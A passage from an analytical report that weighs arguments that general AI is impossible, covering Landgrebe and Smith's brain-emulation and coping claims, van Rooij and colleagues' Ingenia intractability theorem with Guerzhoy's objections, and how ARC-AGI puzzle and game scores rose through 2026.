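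The coping argument combines the environmental and conceptual explanations. It includes the environmental explanation's claim that success in a closed world like Go is little evidence of ability in the open world. But it also implies that neither a better simulator nor a body would be enough, because a robot in a real kitchen would still be running a model, and no model could capture the kitchen and the people in it well enough.

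### Copying one system or building another like it

The logistic map, a short formula, shows what chaos prevents and what it allows. It replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*), then repeats the step with the result. Starting from 0.3, the first step gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the second gives 4 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.5376. The table shows the results for two starting values that differ by one millionth.

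| Step | First sequence | Second sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

A small gap between the two sequences roughly doubles at each step, on average. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so the sequences are unrelated after about 20 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about ten steps.

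But the long-run distribution of values is easy to calculate. For almost every start, the share of values below *a* approaches (2/π) arcsin √*a*. About 20% of the values are below 0.1, 20% are above 0.9, and only about 6% are between 0.45 and 0.55. There are exceptions, such as 0.75, which the formula leaves unchanged. The formula and almost any start are enough to produce another sequence with the same distribution, even though reproducing a particular sequence for long requires knowing its start with extreme precision.

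Simon makes the same distinction for brains. Forecasters cannot predict days ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate hurricanes that behave like hurricanes in general. Likewise, it may be impossible to build a copy of a particular person that would make all the same choices. But a laboratory that wants general intelligence only has to build another system of the same general type, one with human-level intelligence, and it need not be very much like a human brain. Simon compares this to the SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler from the 1980s, which could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but was still used to make music.

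The logistic map is easier to deal with than a brain because it is ergodic. In an ergodic system, the average over one long run equals the average over all the states the system could be in, so a long enough record of the past reveals the overall pattern. In a newer paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the lack of ergodicity the formal core of their case. They borrow Ole Peters's example of a gambler whose wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average over all gamblers grows by 5% a round, while a typical gambler loses about 5%. If everyone starts with £100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but the median gambler has about 52p.

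Even here, anyone who knows the rules can calculate both figures, so non-ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith accept this for the gamble but say that real complex systems are not so regular. That may be true of the details of a brain, but those details differ in every newborn, and most people still grow up generally intelligent. Whatever matters for intelligence must therefore survive a great deal of variation, which makes it more plausible that engineers could build an intelligent system without copying any one brain.

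### Do people cope with the open world?

Landgrebe and Smith also apply non-ergodicity to machine learning. A model's average error in training reliably predicts its later performance only if later cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. They argue that this never happens in an open world that keeps changing, so a low training error does not guarantee good performance later.

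This is a weakness of machine learning, but the lack of a guarantee does not mean that a system will fail. People also learn from a past that differs from the future, with no guarantee that they will cope. People can handle new situations without having practised them, as Landgrebe and Smith would say, but to show that no program could do the same, they would have to identify what people do and why a program cannot do it. DeepMind's AdA has already adapted to unfamiliar rules within a few attempts, although only in worlds similar to those it was trained in.

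Simon objects that "coping" is ambiguous. If it means handling the weather or the stock market as well as someone with an adequate model would, then people do not cope. They pack both sunscreen and an umbrella, lose money on shares and get taken in by fraudsters. If it means getting by with rules of thumb and rough guesses, people do cope, but then a machine might manage with rough models too. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this only exposes a flaw in an argument Simon wrote himself, and that people evolved to cope with constant change. But they do not say how well people cope, so it remains unclear how good a machine's model would have to be.

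Richens and colleagues' theorem that competent agents must contain world models partly supports the coping argument. But the theorem applies to people as well as machines, so if accurate models of the open world are impossible, it gives no reason to think that only people can manage without them. The theorem also assumes that the environment's rules never change, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that this is true of our world.

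### What kind of impossibility is this?

Landgrebe and Smith compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine. They say general AI is mathematically impossible, like a program that could tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist. Rapaport (2024), a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they offer no comparable proof. A perpetual motion machine would break known laws of physics, but no known law rules out general AI. Rapaport thinks they conclude that nobody could ever model complex systems after showing, at most, that nobody currently knows how.

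In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that modelling the brain would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. The book adds that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, says the book may make the strongest argument ever against human-level AI, but thinks that "never" is a very long time and that somebody might still discover the mathematics needed.

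In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith made their claim more precise by saying that nobody can obtain a brain's equations and starting state, given roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and an environment that keeps affecting them. They do not say that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if these were known. The simulated-crow objection to Roli and colleagues therefore does not work against them, because they can agree that such a crow would make tools but deny that anyone could build it.

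But this also makes their claim harder to defend as mathematical. According to the first edition, the impossibility did not come from any shortcoming in the data, but being unable to measure a brain's starting state is such a shortcoming. It would stop someone from copying a particular brain but not necessarily from building a different intelligent system.

They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. The brain itself does not either, so if it can be intelligent without making such predictions, their absence is no reason to deny that the simulation is intelligent.

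### Can engineers build what they cannot model?

Rapaport also rejects the second premise, that the only way to build general intelligence is to emulate the brain. He sees AI as an attempt to find out how much of thinking a computer can do, not necessarily in the way a brain does it. He argues that a useful model has to leave things out, since an agent that tried to take in every detail of the world would be too overwhelmed to act. A self-driving car should have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it does not need a mathematical proof of safety.

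Landgrebe and Smith's definition of "adequate" allows harmless errors, so Rapaport goes too far in claiming that they mean "perfect". They reply that perfection plays no role in their argument, and that nobody can model even how a foraging parrot deals with a new situation. But if approximate models are allowed, Landgrebe and Smith have to show that no approximation could be good enough for general intelligence. Simon doubts this because engineers often find approximations that are good enough. The equations for the motion of several bodies pulling on one another generally have no exact solution in simple formulas, yet NASA steered a spacecraft into an asteroid about 160 metres wide and millions of miles away.

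The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is better evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), scientists had mapped all the connections between its 302 neurons but still could not model its behaviour. This suggests that copying a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, would be extremely difficult. It is much weaker evidence against other ways of building intelligence, since researchers built language models without needing to understand a worm's nervous system.

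Saba objects to the third premise. He points out that a program can rewrite itself while it runs, and that engineers can build and run such a program without a mathematical model of what it will do. Evolution also produced brains without a model. Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody can engineer evolution, because a machine is always a logic system with a fixed set of possible states. But that set can be enormous, and they do not show that it must exclude general intelligence.

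Neural networks make the fourth premise harder to interpret. If a model is a theory that predicts what a system will do before anybody builds it, the engineers who made today's language models did not have one. They chose a network, some text and a training method, then tested the result to find out what it could do. But Landgrebe and Smith count the trained network as a mathematical model, a very long equation with billions of adjustable numbers. On that definition, engineers do not need to write the model down beforehand, because training can find it. The premise then has to mean that training can never find a good enough model. The complexity of the brain does not show this. Landgrebe and Smith believe it mainly because the world keeps changing, so the emulation argument relies on the coping argument.

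### What they say about language models

The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument, adds a chapter on the status of physics, and applies the argument to language models such as ChatGPT. In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith describe these as partial models of a complex system. Such models can capture most of the grammar of a language, but not everything that people do with language. In their view, ChatGPT is still narrow AI because it can respond only to prompts related to its training material, however large that material is.

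Landgrebe and Smith argue that no training set could prepare a model for open conversation, because after only a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in our galaxy. But there are far more possible Go positions than atoms in the observable universe, and AlphaGo still learned to play well in positions it had never encountered. A large number of possibilities therefore doesn't by itself prevent learning. Their argument would have to rely instead on the difference between Go, whose rules never change, and conversation, which people can take in any direction.

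Landgrebe and Smith made a bolder claim in the first edition, in a passage that Rapaport quotes. They said it was impossible "to even begin to collect" the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Nobody has shown that language models can do this in every conversation, but the available data has taken them much further than the claim suggests. In five-minute chats, for example, people have taken GPT-4.5 for a human more often than not.

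Landgrebe and Smith reply that high scores are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models try to fix real software problems. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. When a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, was released, leading models scored only about 23% on it, while similar models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer tasks were also longer and harder.

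Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, but some of the faulty tests rejected correct solutions, which makes it look worse. Memorisation also cannot explain new results, such as the unpublished method of multiplication that AlphaEvolve found. Landgrebe and Smith themselves call language models very effective for programming if people review the output carefully. They are right to distrust individual benchmarks, but this does not show that there is a limit to what training can achieve.

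### What would count against the argument?

The fourth premise, that nobody can build a good enough model of a complex system, may well be true of an individual brain. But the conclusion depends more on the claim that coping with an open world requires a better model than training could ever produce. One way to test this claim would be to have a robot work in a café for a year alongside newly hired people. The owner would change the menu, replace the till and hire new staff, and unforeseen problems would occasionally arise. The robot could keep learning, but its engineers could not step in to solve new problems for it. If it coped as well as the new employees, in this job and in several quite different ones, that would be strong evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's claim.

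If the robot's work got steadily worse as the café changed but the employees' work did not, that would be some evidence for their view. But a missing component or unsuitable training could produce the same result. The evidence would be stronger if the gap remained after engineers had tried many different learners and much more varied training.

Unlike Roli and colleagues, Landgrebe and Smith could not easily dismiss a success as mere imitation, because they define general intelligence partly by how well a system copes. They also say that machines cannot achieve even a crow's general intelligence, so a robot that coped with new situations as well as a crow would refute them.

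## The claimed proof that human-like behaviour cannot feasibly be learned from data

Landgrebe and Smith call general AI mathematically impossible but do not prove it. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claim to prove something narrower in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024). They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like system by machine learning from perfect records of human behaviour. According to their Ingenia Theorem, this would take more computation than could ever be available. Critics object that the theorem is about learning from arbitrary data, and that human behaviour is a special case that may be much easier to learn.

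### What "intractable" means

Suppose a lock has a row of on-off switches and opens at only one combination. Ten switches have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations. A computer that tries a billion combinations a second needs up to about 13 days for 50 switches and 40 trillion years for 100. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more switches in the same time.

Comparing every pair of names on a guest list takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 names and 19,900 for 200, so doubling the list only about quadruples the work. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square, and intractable if no method can.

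Many problems seem intractable, but computer scientists cannot yet prove that they are. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where checking a finished grid is easy but finding the solution seems to require trying many possibilities. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. If the two classes were the same, there would be a fast method for solving giant sudokus and for breaking today's encryption. Most experts believe the classes differ, but this is still a conjecture, as Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) explains. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

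### Ingenia's task

Ingenia receives error-free records, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. The records come from a probability distribution *D*, which specifies how often each situation arises and how people behave in it. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, but has to find a program no longer than a fixed limit *K* that behaves roughly as people do. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

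To make it exact, they write each situation *s* as a string of *n* binary digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the smaller set that people might show in situation *s*. For example, if there are 1,000 possible replies to a greeting and people might give 20 of them, random replies will be acceptable 2% of the time. Ingenia's program *A* only has to do slightly better than that:

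Pr<sub>*s*∼*D*</sub>[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that *A* behaves acceptably in a situation drawn from *D*. On the right, |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| is the chance level, and ε(*n*) is the extra margin. The margin must be non-negligible, meaning it may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. A margin of 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> would be enough, which is a hundredth of a percentage point for situations of 100 digits. The learning method may fail on most attempts, as long as its probability of success, δ(*n*), is also non-negligible.

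Van Rooij and colleagues chose these generous terms deliberately. They reason that if the task is intractable for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers, who have messy data and want a much better imitation.

### How the proof works

The proof is by contradiction. It shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues take to be intractable from a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. In Perfect-vs-Chance, somebody supplies examples that each pair a string of *n* binary digits with an answer, 0 or 1. They also supply a size limit *k* and promise that one of two things is true:

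1. Some fast program no longer than *k* always gives the right answer.
2. No program that short, fast or slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*n*<sup>1−*a*</sup></sup>, where *a* is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The task is to say which case holds. If *a* is 0.5 and the strings have 10,000 digits, the second case allows an advantage over coin-tossing of only 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>. Perfect predictability can still be hard to tell from none, because a short program that gives the answers can be as hard to find as the right setting of the lock, and the answers may look random until somebody finds the program.

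Now suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Van Rooij and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Give the method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations, the answers as behaviours and *k* as the size limit.
2. Test the program it produces on new examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than a coin toss, conclude that a perfect program exists. If not, conclude that no short program can beat chance.

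In the first case, a good program exists, so the method will find one if it is run enough times. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, the probability that 500 attempts all fail is below 1%. In the second case, no program within the size limit beats chance noticeably, so the method can't produce one that does. The procedure therefore nearly always gives the right answer, and it is fast. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, the supposed method for AI-by-Learning cannot exist.

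The theorem assumes that some problems in NP have no fast solution even for a computer that makes random choices (NP ⊄ BPP). This is slightly stronger than assuming that P and NP are different. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that it is also widely believed but unproven. Much of computer science depends on similar assumptions, so it would be odd to reject the theorem on this ground alone.

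### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody will build a human-like or human-level system within the next few decades, and that claims that such systems are inevitable are false. They call existing AI systems "decoys", which look like minds but are not. They reason that every existing system came from a procedure that finished in a realistic time, so by the theorem it must have failed at AI-by-Learning. They predict that careful tests will keep finding large differences between these systems and people. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because quickly modelling the pieces and quickly joining them would be a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

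Van Rooij and colleagues assume that thinking is computation, so that some program generates human behaviour. Their theorem is about the difficulty of finding that program, and would hold even if the program ran quickly. Roli and colleagues, by contrast, think no algorithm could do everything an organism does. Van Rooij and colleagues also value computer models as tools for working out what a theory of the mind implies, but they object to what they call makeism, the belief that building a mind is possible and would be enough to explain it.

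The claim about decoys is doubtful even if one accepts the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems are wrong in "exponentially many situations", but errors can be that numerous and still be rare. If each situation is described by 100 binary digits, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible situations, and a program that is wrong in 1% of them is wrong in about 10<sup>28</sup>.

Ingenia's target is also so low that current systems appear to meet it in at least some settings. A five-minute chat is not a trivially small situation, since it can easily exceed 10,000 binary digits. A random string of letters would almost never be an acceptable reply, whereas people chatting with GPT-4.5 usually took it for a person. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that such tests are too easy, and they cite research that uses rarer features of language to expose models' weaknesses. But the formula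 weights situations by how often they arise in human life, so failures in rare ones count for little. They could also say that systems will fail in longer situations, but the theorem doesn't specify how long, so it is a poor guide to any particular system.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof concerns the wrong data. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter *D* for two things. When they introduce AI-by-Learning, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly.

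The change happens in the first step of the procedure above. The imaginary learning method is supposed to work on human behaviour, but the procedure gives it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. A method that learns to finish English sentences may well fail on encrypted messages, but that would not show that English is unlearnable. The proof works only if AI-by-Learning means learning from every such distribution, and the paper's appendix requires the method to succeed "regardless of the distribution". Under that definition, the theorem shows that some rules are easy to follow but impossible to learn quickly from examples.

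Computer scientists have long known about such rules. Leslie Valiant founded the mathematical theory of learning from examples in 1984. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) notes that he had already raised the possibility of using NP-hardness to show that some learning is intractable. Kearns and Valiant later proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that a fast way to learn certain simple kinds of rule would break well-known codes.

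Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would make some learnable tasks intractable. Every step of the proof still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used to test image recognition. Learning to label ImageNet should then be intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. One could object that ImageNet is a fixed collection, whereas intractability is about what happens as problems grow, but Guerzhoy's second example avoids this objection. The task is to learn whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy to learn however large the images are, yet the argument implies that it is intractable.

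Van Rooij and colleagues present the theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they removed many practical obstacles. Guerzhoy replies that they made Ingenia's task easier in some ways, for example by removing errors from the data, but may have made it harder by letting the data follow any pattern. The theorem is a lower bound only if human data are at least as hard to learn from as the hardest alternatives.

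### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that for every fast learning method there is some distribution on which it fails. To show that human-like AI is infeasible, van Rooij and colleagues need a different claim, that every fast method fails on the distribution of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy compares this with SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A SAT puzzle lists conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays at home" and asks whether some guest list meets them all. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every list of conditions. But if each condition mentions at most two people, a computer can solve the puzzle quickly. "Ann or Bob comes" means that if Ann stays at home, Bob must come, and the computer can follow chains of these implications to see whether they lead to a contradiction. Someone who called a particular puzzle intractable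 because SAT is NP-hard would first have to check that it wasn't one of the easy ones.

Human behaviour might be one of the easy cases because it is highly structured. A chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, and what people see has regular patterns, such as edges that form shapes and shapes that form objects. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys many kinds of rule that computers can learn efficiently, sometimes provided the examples follow a particular distribution.

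Structure in the data helps only a learner that is suited to it. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the same examples. Suppose a lamp is connected to some of 100 switches, and is on whenever an odd number of the connected switches are on. If the switches are set at random, no single switch is correlated with the lamp unless it is the only one connected, so a learner that looks for such correlations usually finds nothing. A learner that tests every possible group of switches has 2<sup>100</sup> to try. But a learner that assumes an odd-or-even rule can treat each example as an equation and find the connected switches from slightly more than 100 examples in less than a second.

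Guerzhoy's example of a useful bias is the convolutional network, which succeeded on ImageNet. It detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. The no free lunch theorem rules out a bias that is best for every problem, but a good bias exists for any particular computable rule. Researchers may never find a good bias for human-level AI, but van Rooij and colleagues would need to prove that it can't be found.

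The term "worst-case" can also mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that hard cases are rare. According to *The subset parity learning problem*, if a standard assumption holds, a rule in the form of a suitably random circuit also cannot be learned quickly from examples, apart from some statistical regularities. Hard rules may therefore be very common among all possible rules. The question is whether human behaviour resembles a random circuit. What language models have learned from text suggests that large parts of it do not, but the remaining parts might.

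### Have van Rooij and colleagues answered?

According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and van Rooij suggest it is important that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample from quickly. Human behaviour should be among these if thinking is a fast computation. Guerzhoy replies that they also include distributions no person would produce, such as strings of ungrammatical nonsense or the output of a code designed to be irreversible.

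Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk van Rooij gave that year, describes the theorem more cautiously, saying that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This wording allows for assumptions that would make the problem easier, which is close to Guerzhoy's point about inductive bias.

In 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They say that the Sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. They treat the theorem as established and do not discuss the objection about the distribution. In the preprint they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition, but in the published version they wrote that the systems "cannot realistically" do so in any reliable,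 domain-general way. The published claim is easier to defend, but it no longer matches the theorem, which rules out even a slight advantage over chance.

### Could anyone repair the proof?

Repairing the proof would first require a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of some feature that makes it hard to learn, and nobody has one. Applying NP-hardness to a single distribution is also a problem. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program generates human behaviour. If *K* allows that program, a method that ignores the data and prints the program would immediately solve AI-by-Learning for that distribution. Engineers cannot use this method because nobody knows the program, but its existence means that NP-hardness is the wrong measure of how difficult the program is to find.

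Van Rooij and colleagues could avoid this by requiring one method that works for a large family of possible people with different upbringings and cultures. They would then have to show that the family is varied enough to include hard cases, perhaps by using the fact that people can follow instructions. If a person can carry out any algorithm by hand, including one that encrypts messages, some human behaviour is as hard to predict as a secret code is to break.

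Guerzhoy sees several difficulties with this idea. People have limited working memory, so they would need pen and paper for a long calculation, and data that included their written steps might be much easier to learn from. Leaving out the steps could make the task impossible for a reason unrelated to intelligence, just as nobody can predict the output of a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key. People may also use only familiar algorithms, and the training data could contain programs for those. Repairing the proof would require finding behaviour that is both unlearnable and important to general intelligence.

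Guerzhoy also argues from human origins that if no physical process could tractably produce creatures with human-level language, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Of the two, he finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ. But evolution had no records of human behaviour to learn from, so it never solved AI-by-Learning, which weakens the argument against this theorem. An observation selection effect could also explain such an unlikely event.

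Children are a better comparison, since they learn much of their behaviour from the people around them. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that evolution gave children the right biases and that engineers have no feasible way to find them. This may be true, but it is a claim about the search for learning algorithms, and the theorem does not establish it.

### What a repaired theorem would support

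As it stands, the theorem shows only that the worst data are hard to learn from, which is not evidence for the strong conceptual explanation. It also does not explain why AI was narrow for so long, because the same reasoning would apply to narrow tasks such as labelling photographs, where machine learning succeeded.

A repaired theorem would support one version of the strong conceptual explanation, that no algorithm can feasibly capture intelligence. It would also apply to machines that are intelligent without being human-like, because Ingenia's target is so low that any machine able to hold a sensible conversation would reach it. More data of the same kind wouldn't make learning feasible, since such a result limits computing time however many examples there are.

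Even a repaired Ingenia Theorem would apply only to learning from records of behaviour. Kearns and Valiant showed that, under standard assumptions about how hard codes are to break, no fast method can learn all finite automata from examples alone. Finite automata are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, like a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. Yet in 1987 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify them efficiently if it may choose its own inputs and ask whether its current guess is right. An environment that lets a learner experiment can make an intractable problem tractable, and the theorem would not show whether human-level intelligence is such a problem.

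## ARC-AGI: puzzles that people and machines meet in the same form

Some tests now measure how well a machine learns by experimenting. The best known is part of ARC-AGI, a series of three tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. People and machines attempt the same unfamiliar puzzles without being told the rules. Each test stays the same while laboratories release new models, so researchers can use it to see what difference a new learner makes. On the newest test, the best score rose from 0.5% to 100% over eight months in 2026. Part of the rise came from the software that connects the models to the test, and part may have come from practice on similar puzzles.

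### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because a system can be skilled without being intelligent. Its designers can build in the knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or give it an enormous amount of practice, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The measure has to account for what the system already knew, how much it practised, and how much the tasks differ from anything it has encountered before.

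*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses learning efficiency as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required. Suppose two people become equally good at a card game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 1,000. The first learned far more efficiently, unless she was already an expert at a very similar game.

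By Chollet's definition, a system that needs the same long training for each new skill never becomes generally intelligent, however many skills it accumulates. It lacks whatever component turns a few examples into a new skill. This is the moderate conceptual explanation, and Chollet's definition makes it measurable. If that component is missing, a system should fail at simple tasks it has not prepared for, and making it larger should not help much.

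*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes the definition but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. This matters little here, because so far this report has used "general intelligence" to mean mainly the ability to learn many kinds of task. Chollet accepts that any measure of intelligence applies only to some range of tasks, and he uses the human range as his standard.

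### One puzzle and one game

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. The second grid is the same except that the black areas completely enclosed by green lines have turned yellow. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format but often combines several rules in one puzzle.

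ARC-AGI-3 consists of games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys or click on a square. The player gets no instructions and has to discover even the aim of the game. One game, tu93, looks like a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to try the keys and work out where it is possible to go, how combat works and how the patrols move. Nothing happens between turns, so fast reactions are no advantage.

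The designers allowed only knowledge they expect everybody to have, such as that objects persist and that things fall and bounce. They avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if one program that could play both was less than half as long as two separate programs put together.

A player's score depends on the number of moves. If a typical successful human takes *h* moves on a level and the machine takes *a*, the machine's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, with a little extra credit for beating the human. Twice as many moves therefore earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. Suppose a machine matches the human on level 1, takes twice as many moves on level 2 and four times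 as many on level 3, then gets stuck. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 11%,

even though it finished three of the five levels. Only moves count, so a machine can think for as long as it likes between them.

### How well people do

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes people about 30 seconds and an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle about five minutes. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

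The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this is partly because of how it chose them. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted it only if at least two of them completed every level. It sent games that were too hard back to their designers. A typical person would not solve every game. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but 48% is consistent with the selection rule.

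Still, somebody who has never seen the game tu93 can learn to play it in minutes by pressing keys, so a digital environment can be rich enough to elicit general skill. This doesn't show that such an environment can produce general skill, because the testers had all spent years in the physical world before playing.

People see each screen of a game as a coloured picture, whereas the models in the official tests receive it as text. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested how much this difference matters by recreating the logic of five of the games in short strings of text. On these versions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 moves per level, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost equal. The same model had scored 0.4% on the original test. This suggests that some of the machines' early difficulty was with spatial layouts rather than with learning rules. But the text versions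 could not fully reproduce the puzzles that are about space, so they may simply have been easier.

### How the scores rose

In 2020 the winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles, using a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. The best competition entry of 2024 reached 53.5%, and leading models now score 98.5%. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster. The best score was about 4% at its launch in March 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize.

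ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. At first ARC Prize published one official score per model, using a plain harness meant to treat all companies alike. It now reports results from both the Standard harness, which continues this approach, and the Provider Adapter, which lets a model use its company's system for remembering earlier work.

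| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.5 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.7 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.0 |

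The March figure comes from a rescoring in April. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% at release, when the human standard was the second-best of ten players. The foundation then changed the standard to roughly the median successful player. The November scores are probably comparable with Astra's 99.9%, because ARC Prize lists that result for Astra rather than the lower one.

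ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, using the Provider Adapter, took fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels. Once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had instead expected move counts to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

Models that did well on the older puzzles could still do badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% respectively. Learning a rule from examples and discovering one by acting seem to be partly separate skills, at least in these models.

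### What changed between the models

The best-understood change is the arrival of reasoning models. Between 2019 and 2024, language models grew enormously and improved on almost every other test, but they made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 until OpenAI's o1 and o3. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the newest language models of early 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without step-by-step reasoning.

The moderate conceptual explanation predicts this pattern, in which performance barely improves when a system is made larger but jumps when a new component is added. The pattern is probably the best evidence for that explanation in any of the cases so far. But ARC-AGI keeps only the test fixed, and reinforcement learning had changed the training environment as well as the learner.

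Chollet's own version of the explanation was more pessimistic. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet recalls a podcast in which Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI and claimed that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. He was right that something was missing, but engineers were able to add it to language models. The systems that now lead his tests are language models with added reasoning.

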